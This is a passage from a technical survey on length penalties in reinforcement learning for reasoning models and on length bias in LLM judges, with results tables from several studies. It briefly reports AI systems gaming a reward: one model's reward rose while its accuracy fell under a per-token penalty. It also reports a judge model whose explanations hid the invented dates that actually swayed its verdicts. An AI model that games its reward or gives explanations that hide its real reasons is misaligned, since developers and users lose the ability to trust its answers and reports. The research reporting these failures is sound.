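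Vollmer didn't retrain the reasoning specialist with the clamp, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the decline. Three other specialists did use it, but they trained for only 2 to 20 steps. The general-knowledge specialist's HMMT score rose from 12.12% to 33.33%, while its AIME score fell from 33.33% to 25.00%. None of the three had a version trained without the clamp for comparison.

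A year earlier, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) had described the same problem and a similar fix in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*. When a correct solution has a negative advantage, they raise that advantage to the smallest positive one in the group. They also stop wrong solutions from getting a positive advantage, which can happen in their setup because a solution that runs past the maximum length earns −1. If one of eight solutions is right, three are wrong and four run too long, the average reward is −0.375, so an ordinary wrong solution, with a reward of 0, is above average.

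Tan and colleagues conclude from their training curves that these misdirected updates lower accuracy. Their full method also gives less credit to the reasoning that comes after the model first reaches the right answer. When they removed this component, only a length penalty with the clip remained. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Average tokens |
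|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 39.8% | 87.8% | 92.8% | 7,591 |
| No length penalty | 55.0% | 42.0% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 7,263 |
| Length penalty with clip | 50.4% | 37.7% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 4,944 |
| Full method | 52.7% | 39.2% | 90.5% | 94.4% | 4,656 |

Even with a clamp protecting the signs, training with the length penalty scored more than four points lower on each AIME contest than training without a penalty. The full method recovered about half of the loss on AIME 2024 and a third on AIME 2025, and it did best on the two easier tests. So a clamp may help, but a length penalty can still lower scores on hard problems.

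### Leaving wrong answers out of the penalty

Vollmer's reward ranks every right solution above every wrong one, but a simple penalty on every token can reverse that order. In one experiment, *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 for every token, whether or not the answer was correct. Under this reward, a right solution scores below a wrong one if it is more than 200 tokens longer.

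After 50 steps, the average solution to a grade-school problem from GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. On those figures, the average reward, which is accuracy minus the length penalty, still rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the penalty fell by about 25 points and accuracy by only 18. Accuracy also fell on three other sets of maths problems, including one on which the model had started at 97.8%.

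Many developers apply the length term only to correct solutions, so that wrong solutions aren't rewarded for being short. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes earlier evidence that this can make training more stable, but calls the reason an open question.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, get a similar effect by multiplication. Their method is GR³, the one that reversed many signs when the Weng group applied it to graded rewards. It multiplies each reward by

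1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

A wrong solution has a reward of zero, so multiplying it by a length penalty changes nothing. Li and colleagues considered requiring every good solution to keep a positive advantage, but rejected the rule as too strict. If all 16 solutions are right and their rewards vary with length, some must be below average and so have a negative advantage. The researchers instead set α so that typical good solutions keep a positive advantage.

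The table shows their comparison of methods after 800 training steps, with token counts in brackets. Correct solutions that exceed the token limit receive a lower reward. The "correct-only" penalty, which comes from earlier work, compares each correct solution's length with the group's average.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 41.0% (12,885) | 87.2% (5,788) |
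| Limit of 4k tokens | 32.5% (3,419) | 86.5% (1,438) |
| Limit of 8k tokens | 34.8% (6,684) | 87.6% (2,918) |
| Correct-only, weight 0.01 | 41.4% (9,544) | 76.0% (1,349) |
| Correct-only, weight 0.2 | 41.3% (10,412) | 60.5% (1,265) |
| GR³ | 44.0% (8,760) | 88.7% (2,405) |

The fixed length limits lowered accuracy on AIME, the harder benchmark, and made little difference on MATH-500. The correct-only penalty maintained accuracy on AIME but lowered it by 11 to 27 points on MATH-500, so exempting wrong answers from the penalty isn't enough to preserve accuracy.

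It is surprising that a weight of only 0.01 caused an 11-point drop. This may be partly because these algorithms usually divide the advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Suppose all 16 solutions are correct, and the short half receive a reward of 1 while the long half receive 0.99. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the long solutions received 0.5. When every solution is correct, the division cancels the weight meant to keep the penalty small.

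Groups like this are common. Mu and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem in two popular training sets, and for more than half of the problems, the solutions were either all correct or all incorrect. But the cancelled weight can't be the full explanation, because GR³ also divides by the spread and did well on both tests.

### Easing the penalty on hard questions

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, blame the loss of accuracy on two faults in the usual design. They analyse a penalty in which a correct solution earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns 0. If p is the pass rate and L the average length of the correct solutions, a correct solution's advantage, before any division, is

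(1 − p) − γ × (length − p·L)

The first fault, which they call dilution of the length baseline, is in the last bracket. The formula should compare a correct solution's length with the average correct length, L, but it uses p·L, which is smaller. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct and average 4,000 tokens, the comparison length is only 1,000, so a correct solution of average length loses credit for 3,000 extra tokens.

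This matters less than it seems to, because the advantage of a correct solution of average length simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − γL). This is positive as long as the average correct solution earns a positive reward, and the penalty shrinks it by the same proportion on hard and easy questions. As with Vollmer's reward, correct solutions get negative advantages more readily on easy questions. With γ = 0.0001 and L = 4,000, a correct solution must exceed 8,500 tokens to get a negative advantage when 4 of 16 solutions are correct, but only 4,375 when 15 of 16 are correct.

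The second fault is that a fixed penalty per token doesn't adjust for difficulty. It penalizes hard problems most, because they tend to need longer solutions, and it may be too weak to remove repetition from solutions to easy ones. Peng and colleagues' method, DDCA, addresses both faults. It calculates the accuracy and length parts of the advantage separately, compares lengths only among correct solutions, and multiplies the length part by the pass rate, which is one eighth if 2 of 16 solutions are correct and seven eighths if 14 are.

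They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on contest problems:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% (1,683) | 85.0% (4,662) | 21.9% (12,158) |
| No length penalty | 85.1% (1,921) | 86.1% (4,166) | 25.0% (11,202) |
| Linear length penalty | 76.1% (421) | 84.3% (3,069) | 23.3% (10,160) |
| DDCA | 85.0% (1,211) | 86.2% (3,248) | 26.5% (9,616) |

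Compared with training without a penalty, the linear penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on AIME but by 9 points on GSM8K, the easiest test, where solutions also shrank by more than three quarters. A second model showed the same pattern. The mismatch argument can't explain this pattern, because it predicts the largest losses on hard problems. Together with the correct-only results on MATH-500, these results suggest that penalties can do serious harm on easy questions, where many short correct solutions can be rewarded and training can keep shortening them.

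DDCA avoided the damage, using 14% to 37% fewer tokens than training without a penalty while being about as accurate or slightly better on all three tests. When Peng and colleagues stopped scaling the penalty by the pass rate, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9% on AIME and was unaffected on MATH-500. When they kept the scaling but again compared lengths across the whole group, AIME accuracy fell only to 25.4%. Adjusting for difficulty therefore seems to have mattered more than fixing the baseline, which fits the algebra. But AIME has only 30 problems, so even with 16 attempts at each, the smaller drop could be noise.

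DDCA is also a useful test of Vollmer's diagnosis, because it can give correct solutions a negative advantage, which the clamp forbids. When every solution in a group is correct, the accuracy part is zero, and any solution clearly longer than its peers gets a negative advantage. Accuracy still held up. If the model always solves a problem, steering it towards shorter solutions does little harm, provided the length penalty weakens when the model starts to fail.

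Mu and colleagues use a simpler rule, applying a length reward only when the share of correct solutions in the group reaches a threshold, so hard problems get no length reward. On four maths benchmarks, this cut the average output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 6,057 tokens to 4,492, with little change in accuracy. Accuracy changed little partly because they picked the shortest checkpoint whose accuracy on a validation set had dropped by no more than one point.

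With a tighter limit on solution length during training, the same reward lowered average accuracy from 62.83% to 60.77%. Most of the loss was again on the easier tests. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.28% to 83.63%, with 40% fewer tokens, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 40.31% to 39.90%.

### How much shortening costs nothing

Reasoning models produce a lot of unnecessary text. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning short and made it answer immediately. The model still solved over 90% of the problems it had originally got right when it kept the first three quarters of its reasoning, and about three quarters of them when it kept the first half. Cutting the reasoning short also corrected some wrong answers, because the model had sometimes reached a good solution and then abandoned it.

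They then trained models partly on these shortened solutions. Their length reward goes only to correct solutions, and even the longest correct solution gets a minimum reward. The table shows average accuracy and token count across five maths benchmarks. LC-R1 also rewards brevity only in correct solutions.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% (4,765) | 74.5% (4,026) |
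| No length reward | 61.1% (3,822) | 76.0% (3,405) |
| LC-R1 | 54.4% (2,682) | 71.8% (2,238) |
| Han and colleagues | 63.3% (2,710) | 75.2% (2,999) |

With the smaller model, Han and colleagues' method produced shorter and more accurate solutions than ordinary training. LC-R1's solutions with that model were almost the same length as theirs but nine points less accurate. With the larger model, Han and colleagues' method used 12% fewer tokens than ordinary training but was 0.8 points less accurate.

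In Metis, the model scored 56.14% on MMLU-Pro before reinforcement learning, with a median of 5,590 tokens. At step 40, the specialist scored 57.29% with a median of 843 tokens, which is effectively the same score at about 15% of the length. On a set of other GPQA questions, the specialist scored 38.40% with 774 tokens, compared with 35.60% with 12,521 tokens before reinforcement learning.

However, the same checkpoint scored 8 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 28 points lower on AIME. Most of that loss came from the first stage, and the later training didn't repair it. Multi-step contest problems, unlike most MMLU-Pro questions, probably need the extra reasoning.

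### Where accuracy begins to fall

Several studies from 2026 have tried to find the point at which shortening becomes harmful. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained several models with different length controls and found that accuracy in both mathematics and programming peaked at an intermediate length. Beyond the peak, the model's most common answer kept improving, but its individual answers varied more. Someone who takes one answer may therefore do best at the peak, while someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one may want longer reasoning.

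*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) studied Qwen3 models question by question and found that reasoning length mattered mainly on questions a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct solutions and dropped when the reasoning was much shorter or longer. This supports penalties that depend on difficulty, though a penalty scaled by the pass rate would still apply at half strength to a question the model solves half the time. The paper also found that rewarding short reasoning sometimes made it longer, so the size of a penalty doesn't reliably predict its effect.

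Accuracy also depends on how much reward a long correct solution keeps. *ExpThink* (2026) tested four values with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 0, long correct solutions earned no more than wrong ones, and accuracy fell sharply. Raising the value to 0.3 recovered part of the loss. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 added another 2 to 7 points on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on one and made solutions over 50% longer. The researchers chose 0.5 because 0.7 used too many tokens. At 0.5, which is also the value Vollmer's reward gave to long correct solutions, the penalty was already reducing accuracy on most benchmarks.

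Two models can shorten their solutions to about the same length and lose different amounts of accuracy. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the 4k-token limit and the lighter correct-only penalty both brought MATH-500 solutions down to about 1,400 tokens, but one model scored 86.5% and the other 76.0%. A model can save the same number of tokens by dropping a third check of its answer or a step it needed.

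*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tries to control which reasoning steps the model drops. A fixed penalty on every step severely lowered accuracy on AIME. Spreading a set total penalty evenly over the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens. Weighting the penalty differently from step to step gave the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens.

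## Telling LLM judges to discount length and style

Correcting an LLM judge can be as simple as adding a sentence to its instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the judge to penalize unnecessary length and to focus on the quality of the information rather than its quantity. As an alternative, it suggests cutting every answer to a fixed length before the judge reads it.

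Cutting answers to a fixed length is the cruder option. A 30-word limit would remove the price from the padded answer to the £80 coat question, because the price comes near the end. It would also remove the result from a careful solution that works through the steps first. The judge would then mark down a correct answer because its result was missing.

Telling a judge to discount length and style leaves the response intact, but it relies on the judge's ability to apply the instruction. To penalize only unnecessary length, a judge has to identify which sentences are unnecessary, and if it can't follow the response's reasoning, it may treat all of that reasoning as unnecessary. The instruction may also have no effect on the judge's scores.

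### Judges told not to prefer longer reasoning

In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) instruct general-purpose models acting as judges to put correctness first and not to prefer longer reasoning by default. Their benchmark, M-JudgeBench, contains 3,712 pairs of answers to questions about images. In the part on length, each pair has one right answer and one wrong one.

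The table shows how often some of these judges picked the correct answer. The last column is an estimate from the other two. A perfect judge would choose the longer answer half the time.

| Judge | Short correct, long wrong | Long correct, short wrong | Chose the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 42.2% | 76.9% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 57% |
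| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 32% |

Under the same instruction, GPT-4.1 strongly favored long answers and Qwen3-VL-4B short ones. Qwen3-VL-4B ranked the wrong answer higher in 60% of the pairs where the wrong answer was short and the correct one long. But the researchers didn't run the judges without the instruction, so it may have caused Qwen3-VL-4B's preference, reduced GPT-4.1's, or had no effect. A direct test would use the same pairs with and without the instruction, and report results separately for pairs where the correct answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. None of the other studies of judges in this section made that comparison either.

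M-JudgeBench also has pairs in which the correct answer is only a line such as "Final Answer: 6" and the wrong one comes with a full chain of reasoning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o picked the correct answer 4.4% of the time, Qwen3-VL-4B 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 23.3%. Every model that supplied answers had failed these questions, so the judges probably couldn't solve them either, but guessing would have scored 50%. The judges seem to have treated visible reasoning as a sign of correctness. Qwen3-VL-4B tends to pick the shorter of two reasoned answers but almost never picks a bare one, so its bias is not simply toward shorter answers.

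### A list of criteria

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) gave judges much more detailed instructions in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-question benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline's. The standard prompt already includes conciseness as a consideration. Their version lists five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and instructs the judge not to favour longer responses. The judge compares the answers on each criterion, then gives an overall verdict.

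This prompt includes a line that encourages overcorrection, which is that short answers typically score higher on correctness. Short answers may be correct more often on average, because they make fewer claims that could be wrong, but a judge that relied on this could rank "£52." above the answer that works out the right price.

The judges don't seem to have favored conciseness. Across the models being compared, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, and only 0.11 with conciseness, averaged over four judges.

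Such correlations can't show which criterion decided the verdicts. A judge might form an overall opinion first and then score the criteria to match, which would also produce a near-perfect correlation. And if the better models in the set happened to write more, conciseness would have a low correlation with the verdicts even if the judge gave it some weight.

A second experiment is more informative because it changed the answers. The researchers made the same kind of change to all of the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again with the same instructions.

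| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized compression almost five times as heavily as a factual error, even though the compressing model was told to keep every factual claim. Some of that penalty may have been fair, since extreme compression can remove explanations and make an answer hard to read, but such a large gap is hard to defend. If anything, the judge still corrected too little for length. The experiment doesn't show whether the instruction to the judge helped, because it didn't include a run with the compressed answers and the original prompt.

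Feuer and colleagues also compared judges' preferences with accuracy. They combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench, which covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Preference training with DPO more than doubled one model's score from the LLM judge on Arena-Hard-Auto, from 18.0 to 40.8. On SOS-Bench, the model's world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8, while instruction following improved by 1.9 points and safety by 5.0. Two other models also gained with the judge and lost world knowledge, but by smaller amounts.

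A judge's explanations are not a reliable guide to whether it has followed its instructions. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached invented dates to 100 pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, and 42% of the time with the labels swapped. It never mentioned the dates in its explanations, and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness. The experiment didn't involve length, but a judge swayed by length could easily give the same sort of reasons.

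### Step-by-step analysis and scoring rubrics

Other prompts try to improve the judging in general and leave length out of it. Soumik tested several on five judges, and reports results on padding for three of them:

- **B0** is a minimal prompt that asks for a verdict with reasoning.
- **S5** requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.
- **S8** combines that analysis with a rubric. The judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth from 1 to 5. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

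As Soumik describes them, none of the three tells the judge to ignore length.

For the padding test, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers with elaboration but no new facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. In 16 pairs, the expanded answer was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored the verdicts by which answer was actually longer. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

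A second test used 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words. Soumik cut each one off at the end of a sentence, keeping about 40% of its length, and measured how often the judge preferred the complete version.

| Judge | Padding bias with B0 | With S5 | With S8 | Complete answers chosen, out of 25, with B0 | With S5 | With S8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
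| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 25 | 24 | 25 |

Four of the five judges moved towards longer answers under both elaborate prompts, the opposite of what overcorrection would produce. Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for the shorter answer (a margin of six verdicts in 50) became a slight preference for the longer one. Individual shifts this small could be noise, but four judges are less likely to shift the same way by chance. S8's tie rule also makes the result more surprising, since extra ties should pull the score towards zero.

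The rubric may be partly responsible, because padding can imitate completeness and reasoning depth, and none of the five criteria rewards brevity. But S5 has no rubric and had a similar effect, so the analysis itself may lead judges to find merit in the extra text. The judges may sometimes be right, because elaboration can improve a 64-word answer even if it adds no facts.

Under S8, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the complete answer 22 times, down from 25, and this is the only result that looks much like overcorrection. The tie rule could account for all three lost cases, because choosing the complete answer in one order and the truncated answer in the other is a tie, which counts as a miss. Llama 3.3, meanwhile, improved by three cases. The test is also rather easy, because an answer that breaks off partway is easier to reject than a short one written to stand alone.

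S5 did improve most judges' accuracy on LLMBar, a harder set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Claude's accuracy on 200 of these pairs rose from 74% to 87%. GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini Flash gained 3 or 4 points, and Gemini Pro stayed the same. A prompt can therefore make a judge more accurate overall while slightly increasing its preference for padded answers. Llama's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 66.5% to 53.5% with S8, probably because S8's tie rule discarded correct verdicts.

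S5 also weakened the preference for markdown over plain prose, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging or telling judges to disregard them, but didn't test either. Some of the preference may be justified, since headings and numbered steps are more useful in a technical answer than in a story, and Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing. But two people (one of them Soumik) chose markdown only 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

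### When extra detail misleads the judge

Even a judge that fully follows an instruction to ignore length might keep a related bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) calls it informativeness bias, a preference for answers that add explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one example, someone asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly states that the picture doesn't show it, while the other gives an invented name, supposedly carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, answered that the name wasn't visible.

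To measure the bias, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 59 points is its informativeness bias. The same calculation for longer and shorter answers gave a length bias of 32.9 points.

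Next, they had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordiness until the two were within five words of each other. The informativeness bias fell to 44.6 points, about three quarters of its original size. The true figure may be lower, because the repetition is usually added to the less informative answer, and that would inflate the measured bias if judges penalize repetition.

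The gap is also partly rational. People had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the original pairs, so a judge that can't identify the true answer will do fairly well by picking the more detailed one. But it will also reward made-up details that are stated confidently.

One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. The standard Arena-Hard-Auto prompt does something similar. Zou and colleagues tested this and a method of their own, BIRCH, in which the judge first corrects both candidate answers against the image, merges them into one reference, and compares the originals with it. These are GPT-4o's results:

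| Method | Accuracy, more informative is better | Accuracy, less informative is better | Overall accuracy | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% | 32.9 |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% | 16.9 |
| BIRCH | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% | 20.3 |

Using the judge's own answer as the reference halved the length bias but lowered overall accuracy, because the judge began to reject true details that the reference didn't mention. In one example, it marked down an answer for correctly describing the position of a road sign. This method overcorrects, but it would look like the best of the three if length bias were the only measure. BIRCH avoids much of the problem because its reference covers the details in both candidates. However, it takes about twice as long to run, and the judge is still wrong more often than right when the less informative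 answer is better.

Zou and colleagues also argue that telling judges to ignore length can't eliminate informativeness bias. That seems likely, because much of the bias remained when the lengths matched, but they didn't test the instruction.

### Training pairs in both directions

Developers can also train a judge on pairs in which they know which answer is correct. If they are worried about length bias and use only pairs that set a short correct answer against a long wrong one, the judge can get every pair right by choosing the shorter answer, without checking either. Nothing in the training would discourage it from ranking a short wrong answer, such as "£52.", above a long correct one.

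To remedy this, M-JudgeBench's companion training method uses four kinds of pair. It generates solutions one step at a time, branching into many alternative continuations, which produces right and wrong solutions of both lengths, long and short. The table shows how well a judge would do on each kind of pair by always choosing the shorter answer.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Accuracy of choosing the shorter |
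|---|---|---|
| Short correct | Long wrong | 100% |
| Long correct | Short wrong | 0% |
| Short correct | Short wrong | about 50% |
| Long correct | Long wrong | about 50% |

With equal numbers of each kind, the shortcut is no better than guessing. To do better, the judge has to find some sign of correctness.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B in three ways and tested it on M-JudgeBench. The ordinary training data were about 142,000 preference pairs from public collections.

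| Training | Short correct, long wrong | Long correct, short wrong | Bare correct answer, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 40.3% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary pairs | 97.9% | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| Ordinary pairs plus 13,000 of the four kinds | 96.6% | 16.0% | 25.8% |
| Ordinary pairs, then reinforcement learning on a mixture | 80.3% | 41.9% | 32.4% |

After ordinary training, the judge ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one in almost 94% of the pairs in the second column. Fein and colleagues found a much milder form of this failure in reward models. When both answers contained reasoning, the judge chose the shorter one about 96% of the time, up from 68%. The training wasn't intended to teach this preference. The preferred answers in the public data may have been shorter on average, but the paper doesn't give their lengths.

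A developer could easily have missed the damage, because the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a widely used test of multimodal judges, rose from 61.8% to 75.9% over the same training. Its overall score on M-JudgeBench also rose slightly, because gains on other kinds of pair outweighed the loss.

Ordinary training lowered accuracy on the long correct answers by 20 to 34 points for all six models the researchers tried, including Qwen3-VL-4B. Adding the four kinds of pair recovered 2 to 17 points for five of the models and none for the sixth.

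Reinforcement learning worked better, returning Qwen3-VL-4B to roughly its starting performance on long correct answers while keeping some of the other gains. The researchers credit the training method, but the data mixture also changed. The four kinds of pair made up about 8% of the data in the third row and nearly half of the reinforcement learning data in the fourth. A small number of pairs in both directions may not be enough to outweigh a large set that leans one way.

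### What a request for concision does to the writer

If developers train a policy on a judge's verdicts, telling the judge to reward concise answers pushes the policy to write them. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied what else changes when a model tries to be concise. They asked three models to reply to the opening messages of conversations, either with no instruction about style or with a request to show one of 12 traits, such as "concise" or "friendly". A judge, Qwen3-8B, then compared the styled replies with the plain ones on all 12 traits.

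Replies written to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Instructing Llama-3-8B to be both concise and expert raised its win rate for expertise from 28% to 71% but lowered its win rate for concision from 81% to 48%, about the same as with no style instruction.

These figures reflect the verdicts of one small judge, Qwen3-8B, which may itself treat length as a sign of expertise. Nobody checked whether the concise replies were less accurate. But a policy trained on such verdicts would face the same trade-off even if they weren't.

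The judge distinguished concision from efficiency. Replies written to sound expert won 66.0% of comparisons on efficiency but 42.5% on concision, so the judge could rate a fuller answer as efficient. A rubric that rewards answers for using words well might therefore harm thorough answers less than one that rewards them for being short. This would need testing on answers whose correctness is known.

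### Word limits in debate

Setting a length limit before anyone writes avoids the worst fault of truncation, because each writer can fit the essential points into the space. This suits debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, because giving both sides the same limit prevents either from winning by saying more.

Equal length limits can still favour the wrong side, because a mistake is often quicker to state than to correct. In the coat example, one debater could write "25% and 10% make 35%, so it costs £52." The other has to explain that the second cut applies to £60, not £80. A ten-word limit would leave room for the error but hardly for the correction, and M-JudgeBench's bare answers show that a correct claim can do badly without its reasoning. Researchers could check whether a limit is too tight by running the same debates at several lengths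 and measuring how often the judge picks the correct answer at each.
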